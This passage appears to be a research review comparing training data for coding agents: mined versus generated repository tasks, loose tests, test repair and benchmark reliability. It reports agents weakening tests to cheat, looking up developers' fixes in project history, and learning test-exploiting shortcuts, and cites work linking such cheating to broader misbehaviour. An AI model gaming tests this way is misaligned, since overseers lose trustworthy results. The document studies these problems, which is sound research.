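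The patches that introduce accidental bugs touch about four files on average, so training on them might help with real issues that require changes in several files. The subset of SWE-bench Verified that Sonwane and colleagues used has only 40 such issues. They ran each trained model on these issues three times, and each model succeeded in between one and three of its 120 attempts, far too few to compare the training sets.

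### Adding generated tasks to mined ones

Tao and colleagues built SWE-Lego by adding generated tasks to mined ones. The teacher model produced 5,010 usable trajectories from the mined tasks and 9,100 from the generated ones. Generated tasks made up only 43% of SWE-Lego, but they supplied almost two thirds of its successful trajectories because the teacher solved them more often.

As Tao and colleagues added more generated tasks to each of a fixed set of repositories, the student's score on SWE-bench Verified rose, though they still credit the mined tasks with most of the benefit. Each addition also gave the student more trajectories to learn from, so the experiment shows that extra generated tasks are better than no extra tasks, but not that they are as good as the same number of extra mined tasks, which many projects can't supply.

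### Tasks adjusted to the learner

In all these experiments, the training tasks stayed the same while the model improved. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, instead generated new tasks to suit each improved version of the model. (This is a different group from the one behind RealSWE.) They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on about 1,500 generated tasks. The model had no teacher to imitate, although a separate model wrote the tasks:

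1. The task-writing model starts from a real repository and writes an issue text, a gold patch and hidden tests.
2. The task must pass the two-run check.
3. The current version of the student attempts the task several times.
4. If the student succeeds too often or too rarely, the system revises the task and tries again, or discards it.
5. The task enters the training set once the student solves it in about half of its attempts.

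After 200 training updates on about 300 tasks, the process starts again with the improved student. Kim and colleagues ran five rounds. In the last round, they accepted any task that the student solved at least once but in no more than half of its attempts.

In one task from OptBinning, a Python library that groups data into intervals, the revisions changed only the issue text, not the code, gold patch or tests. In one version, the task was to find the narrowest interval that covers enough of the data, but the text didn't specify whether the endpoints count, and the student never solved it. Another version included the class and method names, the failing input and the error, and the student always solved it. The accepted version defined the endpoints and the width without identifying the faulty code, and the student solved it half the time.

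Aiming for a middling success rate removes some issue texts that are too vague or too revealing but, like other difficulty filters, can't identify faulty tests. The tests were probably loose in places. Kim and colleagues found a matching test for only 28% to 38% of the requirements they extracted from the issue texts, depending on the round.

They tracked success on each round's own tasks, from the first quarter of training to the last, as well as the score on SWE-bench Verified:

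| Round | Gain on the round's own tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Gain on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 39.4% | |
| 1 | 11.7 points | 49.1% | 9.7 points |
| 2 | 3.4 points | 53.1% | 4.0 points |
| 3 | 5.6 points | 56.7% | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 3.0 points | 59.1% | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 5.4 points | 61.5% | 2.4 points |

Success on real issues rose in every round and did not stall as it would under overfitting. The fifth round came closest to a stall, with a gain on the generated tasks more than twice as large as the gain on the real ones. But the student practiced each task roughly 20 times in a round, so some of its gain on the generated tasks may be memorization. Testing it on new tasks from the same generator, kept out of training, would show whether the improvement extends beyond the tasks it practiced.

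At least one useful habit carried over from the training tasks. The starting model checked its work in 53.4% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified, and the final model in 94.3%. The tests in the training tasks were hidden, so checking repairs in other ways would have helped the model during training.

Kim and colleagues also trained the model on mined tasks that they had filtered for difficulty. It reached 48.0% with about 300 of these, compared with 49.1% after the first round of generated tasks. With about 1,500 mined tasks it reached 53.4%, according to Liu and colleagues, compared with 61.5% after five rounds of generated ones.

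The eight-point gap at the larger size has several possible causes. The generated tasks became harder as the student improved, but Kim and colleagues also penalized long answers from the third round on. In the fifth round, they used a stronger task-writing model and doubled the student's limits on text and steps. The nearly equal scores at 300 tasks suggest that where the tasks came from mattered less than renewing them. Choosing new mined tasks for each version of the student could test this, and large collections such as SWE-Universe should make that possible.

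### The same score from older tasks

Liu and colleagues reached 62.0% with the same starting model but without this task generation. They used R2E-Gym's 3,606 tasks with the original issue texts and tests, although their own audit had found many of the tests too loose. They needed about 43,500 attempts to reach that score, compared with 256,000 for the whole FrogNano run.

The 62.0% comes from their best checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which they chose by its score on SWE-bench Verified. Scores between updates 300 and 500 averaged 58.4%. Kim and colleagues also used SWE-bench Verified to choose checkpoints. When Liu and colleagues tested FrogNano themselves, it scored 60.4%, so the two final models are about equally good.

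Liu and colleagues achieved this by improving the training recipe, meaning everything other than the tasks. To find faults in the recipe, they trained the model repeatedly on the same 160 tasks. The model could already solve each task occasionally, so it should eventually have solved nearly all of them. With one public training program, its success rate rose to about 70% and then collapsed. After their corrections, the rate reached 95.8%.

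One correction ended an attempt without reward when the agent issued a malformed command. The usual software repairs such commands, so the model can earn rewards for mistakes that the software fixed. The program that generates the attempts and the program that trains the model can also calculate different probabilities for the same text, and another correction reduced this difference. Without these corrections, a comparison of two datasets could depend mainly on when each training run began to collapse.

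Other parts of the recipe can also change scores by more than the choice of tasks does:

| What changed | Model | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software, with no training | Qwen3.5-4B | 8.3% to 37.2% |
| Teacher, from GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4, on similar tasks | Qwen3-32B | 31.4% to 49.9% |
| Fine-tuning method, on the same trajectories | SWE-Lego's 32B model | 48.8% to 52.6% |
| Added bugs, from deliberate to accidental | Qwen3-32B | 49.9% to 51.9% |

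The first row comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that Qwen3.5-4B used up all its steps in about 96% of attempts in R2E-Gym's agent software, often without submitting a patch. They wrote a simpler program called Leaf, which has five basic tools and lets the agent finish by giving an answer without calling a tool. MiniMax-M2.5, a much larger model, scored 66.5% with both programs. When the agent software is clumsy, a small model can gain a lot from any dataset that teaches it to submit its work before it runs out of steps.

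In the second row, GPT-5 was a worse teacher than Claude Sonnet 4, although it solved more of the training tasks. GPT-5 wrote very little explanation alongside its actions, and Sonwane and colleagues think a student needs those explanations to learn when to take which action. In the third row, Tao and colleagues stopped the student from imitating the teacher's mistaken steps and gave it short trajectories before long ones.

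How good a dataset looks can depend on whether it is judged by the gain from training or by the final score. Qwen3.5-4B started at 39.4% in the FrogNano experiments and at 47.4% with Liu and colleagues' agent software. It ended near 62% in both cases, so training added 22 points in the first and 15 in the second. The generated tasks therefore look much better than R2E-Gym's when judged by gain, but the same when judged by final score.

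Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these differences, but a training recipe can still suit one dataset better than another. Kim and colleagues developed their recipe around generated tasks, so more tuning might have raised the scores for mined tasks too.

In a later run by Liu and colleagues, the recipe also produced what looks like overfitting. The same 4-billion-parameter model, trained on a filtered mixture of tasks, peaked at 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified and then lost 8.6 points over the next 200 updates, while the training reward barely fell. But the training program had retired tasks that the model solved in all eight attempts, and it kept counting them as solved in that reward.

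Liu and colleagues retested the model on a sample of its retired tasks. Its average reward fell from about 0.95 at update 350 to about 0.85 at update 500, so it was also getting worse at its training tasks. A larger model, with 9 billion parameters, kept its reward of 0.97 on its own retired tasks. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to retain old skills while learning new ones.

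### Other agent software and languages

FrogNano trained only in Leaf, so Kim and colleagues also tested it in mini-SWE-agent, which offers a single tool for running terminal commands. It scored 56.4% there, compared with 43.8% for the starting model. This 12.6-point gain is a little over half of the 22.1-point gain in Leaf, so part of what the model learned was probably how to use Leaf. Some of the skill that carried over was finishing within the step limit, which the starting model reached in 31.6% of its attempts in mini-SWE-agent and FrogNano reached in 9.8%.

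Skills learned on Python tasks also helped with other languages. Liu and colleagues tested their R2E-Gym model on SWE-bench Pro V2, which includes several languages. Its score rose from 37.9% to 60.5% overall (22.6 points) and from 46.6% to 64.8% on the Python tasks (18.2 points), so the gain must have been larger in the other languages. The starting model had presumably seen plenty of code in those languages already, but training on Python tasks could still improve its searching, editing and checking, which differ little between languages.

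### Other kinds of work

Agents trained only to repair bugs can get worse at related work. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on three benchmarks. Besides SWE-bench Verified, they used SWT-Bench, where the agent writes a test that reproduces a reported bug, and Commit-0, where it rebuilds a library from an almost empty repository:

| Training set | Origin of the tasks | Repairing bugs | Writing tests | Rebuilding libraries |
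|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.0% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| SWE-Gym | Mined | 20.6% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| R2E-Gym | Real commits, partly generated tests and issues | 34.4% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| SWE-smith | Generated | 40.2% | 13.8% | 7.5% |
| SWE-Playground | Generated | 31.2% | 18.1% | 10.4% |

Training on SWE-Gym or R2E-Gym made the model much better at repairs but cut its success at writing tests by about two thirds. SWE-Gym's tasks are all mined, so this loss isn't limited to generated tasks. The SWE-smith model also trained only on repairs, yet it improved at writing tests, possibly because its teacher was prompted to write a script reproducing the error before making any repair, which is similar to writing a test.

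SWE-Playground did best on the two less common kinds of work, with only 704 trajectories. But 183 of those trajectories involved writing tests that expose a bug and 28 involved rebuilding a library, so the model had practiced both. The table therefore shows that a generator can supply practice in whatever its makers choose, but not how well SWE-Playground prepares a model for work they didn't anticipate.

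Practice in one kind of work may also help with another. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 213 repair trajectories, and it solved 11.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Adding 280 trajectories from building projects left the score unchanged, but adding another 211 from writing tests and rebuilding libraries raised it to 17.0%. Since the first addition brought no gain, the larger number of trajectories probably does not fully explain the improvement.

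FrogNano's tasks also became more varied. Bug repairs fell from 85.2% of tasks in the first round to 40.7% in the fifth, as more tasks involved new features, restructuring and speed improvements. The final model scored 31.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose command-line tasks include system administration and scientific computing. It also repaired 47.3% of the 230 security flaws in PatchEval-Verified, which come from projects in Python, JavaScript and Go.

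In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues (December 2026) use a mathematical framework to predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. FrogNano shows no obvious sign of this. Kim and colleagues found attempts to cheat in no more than about 3% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified in any round. Most were edits that weakened a test, and the grading software blocked all the attempts. But this count would miss an agent that seeks reward without cheating openly.

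### How far to trust SWE-bench Verified

Nearly all these results depend on SWE-bench Verified, which resembles some of the training sets. Yang and colleagues expected tasks made by undoing pull requests to do best in their comparison because those tasks are the most like SWE-bench. But they excluded the benchmark's 12 repositories from the main SWE-smith dataset, so a high score shows that the skills carry over to unfamiliar code and to bugs that developers made. It is much weaker evidence of how well agents handle large changes or the short, casual requests that developers often send them.

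Agents could also look up some of the answers on SWE-bench Verified, because its older containers included the developers' later repairs in the project history. Tao and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 57.6% with that history available and 52.6% without it. This five-point difference is larger than most of the gaps between training sets, so scores from before September 2025, when the leak was closed, may be too high by different amounts.

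Removing the history doesn't affect what a model memorized in training. Like the leading models that OpenAI examined, the Qwen models in these experiments may have seen some of the solutions then. If so, reinforcement learning could raise a model's score just by teaching it to finish and submit repairs it had partly memorized.

The results on SWE-bench Pro are harder to explain this way, because its repairs are longer and neither group used it to choose checkpoints. Liu and colleagues' R2E-Gym model rose from 25.0% to 38.3% on it, and FrogNano scored 37.0% when they tested it. But the benchmark's tasks also come from public repositories, so memory could account for part of the gain.

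## Repairing the tests, and whether agents then learn more

When an audit finds loose tests, the task maker can discard the task or add a test that catches what the existing ones miss. Adding a test preserves the environment, the issue text and the gold patch, which take far more work to replace. But the new test may be wrong too, and the effort is worthwhile only if training with better tests produces better agents.

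### How a repair works

In the SWE-smith version of `chunk`, the injected bug started the loop at 1, and the developers' only test split four items into pairs. Repairing that test takes four steps:

1. Find a wrong patch that passes. Here, it could be one that fixes the start of the loop but keeps only full pieces.
2. Write a test that this patch should fail, such as `assert chunk([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 2) == [[1, 2], [3, 4], [5]]`.
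3. Run the new test on the gold patch. If it fails, the test is faulty.
4. Run it on the wrong patch. If it passes, the test blocks nothing.

The task maker keeps the test only if the gold patch passes and the wrong patch fails. This test is fair even though the issue text doesn't cover leftover items, because the broken starting code already keeps a short last piece and nobody asked for that to change.

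A test can pass with the gold patch, fail with an empty patch, and still reject a correct solution. Liu and colleagues give an example from Microsoft's Linux agent for Azure, in which the help text omits a command-line flag. The gold patch made the function `usage()` return the help text, and the test looks for the flag in the returned value. A patch that only adds the flag to the text the function prints fails, although it does what the issue asks. That test came with the task, but a model repairing tests could easily write a similar one.

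When Liu and colleagues had a model strengthen tests, they therefore required every new check to follow from the issue text or the project's established public behavior. They forbade checks tied to private helper functions, call counts or the gold patch's wording. The two runs can't enforce these rules, so compliance depends on the model's judgment.

### How often the new tests are wrong

Rajan tried to repair 11 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified audit, using Claude Sonnet 4 to write new tests. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. Rajan examined six such failures from another run and traced each to an ordinary mistake. One test expected Django's `escape()` function to decode HTML symbols, but the function encodes them. Another passed the same argument to a function twice.

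Asking a language model whether a new test blocks the wrong patch is less reliable than running the test. Across four versions of the procedure, Rajan's model judge approved 92 tests, and running them gave a clear result for 61. The judge was right about 31 of those. Another 14 failed on the gold patch, and 16 passed on both the gold patch and the wrong one, so they blocked nothing. When Rajan discarded tests that failed on the gold patch before the judge saw them, the judge was right in 26 of 42 cases.

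Errors in single tests add up, because a task counts as repaired only if its tests block every known wrong patch. Eight of the 11 tasks had a confirmed wrong patch. In the version without the gold-patch run, the judge marked seven of these eight as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The other versions repaired at most two, partly because a file mix-up gave the test writer different wrong patches from the ones that had passed. The first version of Rajan's paper relied on the judge and reported nine of the 11 tasks as repaired.

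With both runs in place, the procedure worked much better on training data. Rajan obtained a verified test for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's trajectories. The high failure rate counts individual tests, so it is compatible with this result. If each attempt independently has a 38% chance of passing on the gold patch, five attempts have a 91% chance of producing at least one passing test. However, models had also labelled the 324 fixes as wrong, so a verified test may block a patch that a person would accept.

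A verified test may also reject patches that nobody has examined. Rajan wrote tests to catch 12 wrong patches on eight DeepSWE tasks, then ran them on all 437 passing patches that leaderboard models had submitted for those tasks. The tests rejected the original 12 and 19 others that nobody had reviewed. Those 19 could also be wrong, or they could be correct patches that the new tests wrongly reject.

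### Training on the same tasks with stronger tests

Liu and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. The language model that had audited their tasks tried to strengthen the tests of all 5,351 tasks it had labeled too loose, and its revised tests were accepted for 4,909. Some of the changes were small. For example, one original test, `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, passes for any non-empty list because Python treats the second argument as an error message rather than the expected length. The new test checks the list's exact contents.

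Their acceptance check was weaker than the four steps above. They ran the new tests on the gold patch and on the broken starting code, but not on a wrong patch that had passed the old tests. They added that run later but have applied it to only 20 tasks. In another 114 tasks, the model wrote new tests that the grading program never counted.

In the later check, a successful repair let the tests catch a faulty patch to doccmd, a tool that runs commands on the code blocks in documentation. Users wanted to give doccmd whole directories. The patch searched directories only for `.md` and `.rst` files, ignoring any other file types the user had configured, and still passed all 49 original tests. The stronger tests use a custom file type, so the patch fails them.

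Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. With the stronger tests, the model solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified at step 200. With the original tests, it scored no higher than 55.5% through step 350. By step 250, the model had mastered 29.0% of the training tasks under the stronger tests and 40.9% under the original ones.

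A model can master fewer tasks and still score higher because the training program retires mastered tasks. Under loose tests, some of the eight passing attempts can be wrong, so the model stops practicing tasks it can't yet do. Liu and colleagues treat the 12-point gap in mastery as an estimate of how much mastery under the loose tests was false. The estimate is rough because the two models learned from different rewards and the new tests may also reject some correct repairs.

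The model trained with stronger tests led at every step where the two models were compared. But most comparisons in the paper use only one training run for each version, and scores vary a lot within a run. In the earlier run on R2E-Gym, the score passed 60% at five checkpoints between steps 220 and 380 and fell as low as 56.5% in between. A gap of 3.6 points between two checkpoints could therefore be chance. A lead at every step is better evidence, though weaker than it seems, because all the checkpoints come from the same two runs.

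The effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary training set, because every task in this experiment had tests that the audit had found too loose, compared with 30% of all the validated tasks. About 60% of the experiment's tasks came from Scale-SWE, whose tests an agent probably wrote, so the result is relevant to model-written tests. It doesn't cover injected bugs like SWE-smith's.

### Training on filtered tasks

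Liu and colleagues also compared the 7,500 tasks that passed their audit with 7,500 others drawn from the same three sources in the same proportions. The accepted tasks included the 1,233 with rewritten issues. One of the original issues, for the project-template tool Cookiecutter, was a request to preserve existing files when a hook script fails. Two of the three tests that decided the reward checked that files were preserved after a different kind of failure, so a patch that did only what was requested earned no reward. The rewritten issue covers every failure that interrupts the tool after it has started writing the project.

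The model trained on accepted tasks scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five checkpoints compared. By step 250 it had mastered 35.3% of its tasks, against 23.8% for the other model. Stronger tests had lowered mastery, but here it rose, probably because the filter removed many tasks on which even correct patches fail.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of filtering an ordinary dataset. Liu and colleagues call the other 7,500 tasks unfiltered, but the audit had rejected 91% of them. It would accept about 42% of a random selection of validated tasks. The experiment also kept the two sets the same size, while real filtering leaves fewer tasks to train on.

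After the full training run on the 7,500 accepted tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, three points more than the model trained on unfiltered R2E-Gym tasks. The two models tied at 38.3% on SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Pro V2, the model trained on the accepted tasks scored slightly lower, 59.7% against 60.5%.

Some of the three-point gain may come from selection, because Liu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to choose both the checkpoint and the settings for generating answers. The model trained on filtered tasks did score higher on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro V2 (68.1% against 64.8%), so it must have done worse in the other languages. The two runs also differed in the number of tasks and in several training settings.

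That run left out the strengthened tests. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on both the accepted tasks and those with strengthened tests improved from 56.2% to 65.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 48.8% to 70.2% on SWE-bench Pro V2. The same model trained only on the accepted tasks peaked at 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, but two other settings differed between these runs. There was no 9-billion-parameter run on unfiltered tasks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better data.

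### An experiment with almost no effect

On much smaller problems, stronger tests barely changed what models learned. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models by reinforcement learning on 250 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. One version rewarded solutions that passed MBPP's own tests, about three per problem, and the other rewarded solutions that passed a separate set of about 105 tests per problem.

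Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the design and the main analysis before collecting the data. Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, for 400 steps with each set of tests and repeated this with five random seeds. Training with more tests produced a gain of 0.20 percentage points on 292 new problems, all graded with the larger sets of tests. The 90% interval runs from −0.42 to 0.74, well below the 1.5 points Zhang had chosen in advance as the limit for a negligible effect.

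MBPP's tests did reward wrong code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded solutions that failed the larger test sets and found that 47.57% were actually wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the failures cluster on certain problems. Many of the other solutions failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

Wrong solutions were still a small part of what the model learned from. Zhang gives two figures for the share of rewarded solutions that failed the larger test sets, about 15% in one passage and 8.8% in another. Either way, only about 4% to 7% of the rewarded solutions were actually wrong, close to the rate Rajan found in SWE-smith's trajectories.

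The model also didn't learn to produce more wrong solutions that earned rewards. The share of rewarded solutions that failed the larger test sets stayed flat during training, and untrained models already gave most of the same wrong answers. On the problem that Zhang examined most closely, all 55 wrong solutions were different programs, so the model had not settled on one trick.

The training method helps explain this. Within a group of eight attempts, a wrong attempt that passes the tests gets the same reward as a correct one, so the algorithm doesn't favor wrong attempts over correct ones unless every passing attempt in the group is wrong. That happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing attempt.

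Zhang also trained two other small models, from different developers, for 800 steps, and they showed no growth in this kind of group either. But for one of them, a rise of about four points could easily have gone undetected.

### Imitation with and without careful checking

The largest reported gain comes from rejection-sampling fine-tuning. ExLabel, the system from *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* that draws on earlier human reviews, judged whether each task had a clear issue text and adequate tests. The experiment began with 5,000 mined tasks from SWE-rebench and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the teacher. Each filter removed the tasks it judged to be poor, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model then learned from the successful trajectories that remained:

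| Filter | Tasks removed | Trajectories kept | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,309 | 54.4% |
| Language model with a plain prompt | 2,140 | 1,424 | 51.0% |
| Language model shown similar reviewed tasks | 2,248 | 1,390 | 57.8% |
| SPICE, an earlier system with fixed criteria | 4,124 | 582 | 57.6% |
| Codex, a coding agent | 2,471 | 1,361 | 57.4% |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | 2,465 | 1,330 | 55.6% |
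| ExLabel | 3,276 | 1,087 | 66.2% |

ExLabel scored 11.8 points higher than the full dataset, with fewer than half as many trajectories. The 21.7% advantage reported in the paper is the relative gain.

That is a surprisingly large effect, since no other filter gained more than 3.4 points and one lost 3.4. The experiment has only one score per filter and no margins of error. With the model used here, ExLabel also wrongly rejected 21% of the Python tasks that human reviewers had considered adequately tested, and 30% of those in other languages.

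Some of the gain may be specific to the benchmark. Many of ExLabel's lessons come from the same human reviews that OpenAI used to choose the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, so ExLabel may select training tasks whose issue texts and tests resemble the benchmark's.

Shen and colleagues trained good agents without running any tests. They tell a teacher model that there is a certain kind of bug related to a randomly chosen function, and let it choose what to change. The teacher then describes its change as a pull request and tries to reproduce it from that description alone. If the second patch contains six of the ten lines changed in the first, the overlap is 0.6.

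Students trained on up to 7,400 of these second attempts performed about the same regardless of how much overlap was required, even when none was. Students trained on the first attempts, which had nothing to match, did about as well. Shen and colleagues call full overlap "hard" verification, but it means only that the second patch repeats every line of the first. Both patches could be wrong, so this experiment doesn't compare tested patches with untested ones.

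They come closer to that in a comparison with SWE-smith, whose trajectories did pass tests. They used the same teacher, the same 32-billion-parameter student and 4,776 trajectories from each source, taking only attempts with full overlap from their own data. The student scored 30.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on their data and 25.3% after training on SWE-smith's. Both the tasks and the checking differed, and SWE-smith's data had worked better with an older Qwen model. Still, a training set can evidently be useful without any tests.

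### Why the results differ

| Comparison | Training | Model size | Tasks | Effect of stricter checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, stronger tests | Reinforcement | 4 billion | Real code changes, many with model-written tests | 59.1% at step 200, against at most 55.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, filtering | Reinforcement | 4 billion | Same sources | Ahead at all five checkpoints |
| Zhang | Reinforcement | 1.5 billion | Short exercises | 0.20 points |
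| *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* | Imitation | 9 billion | Mined | 11.8 points |
| Shen and colleagues | Imitation | 32 billion | Generated changes, no tests | No clear difference |

Reinforcement learning and imitation learning each have one study with a clear gain and one with almost none. Faulty tests should matter more in reinforcement learning, but that alone can't explain these results.

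The amount of wrong reward probably explains part of the difference between the two reinforcement learning studies. Liu and colleagues used only tasks whose tests the audit had found too loose, while Zhang used ordinary problems on which a small fraction of the rewarded solutions were wrong.

The kind of task probably matters as well. A short exercise offers few shortcuts, and a wrong solution that passes one problem's tests usually doesn't help with the next. An agent in a repository can learn shortcuts that work on many tasks, such as fixing only the example in the issue text or looking up the developers' fix in the project's history. Larger models may also be better at finding these shortcuts, but model size and kind of task changed together in these studies, so their effects can't be separated.

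Training length is a weaker explanation. Zhang saw no growth in wrong rewards over 800 steps, while Liu and colleagues' two models already differed at step 200. The two studies' steps are not equivalent, however, because an attempt in a repository can involve up to 100 actions and an MBPP solution is a single short answer.

The results of the two imitation studies may differ because Shen and colleagues varied how closely a patch had to match another patch, while ExLabel removed whole tasks. Removing tasks with incomplete issue texts can keep a teacher's lucky guesses out of the training data. The vague instructions Shen and colleagues used don't lead to such guesses, because their teacher had no hidden tests to pass.

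Learning to exploit tests deliberately may lead models to misbehave more broadly. Rajan and Zhang both cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found this effect in models that learned to cheat in real coding environments. Zhang argues that honest-looking mistakes that happen to pass don't involve the cheating behind that result, but the MBPP experiment did not test whether rewarding them has the same effect.
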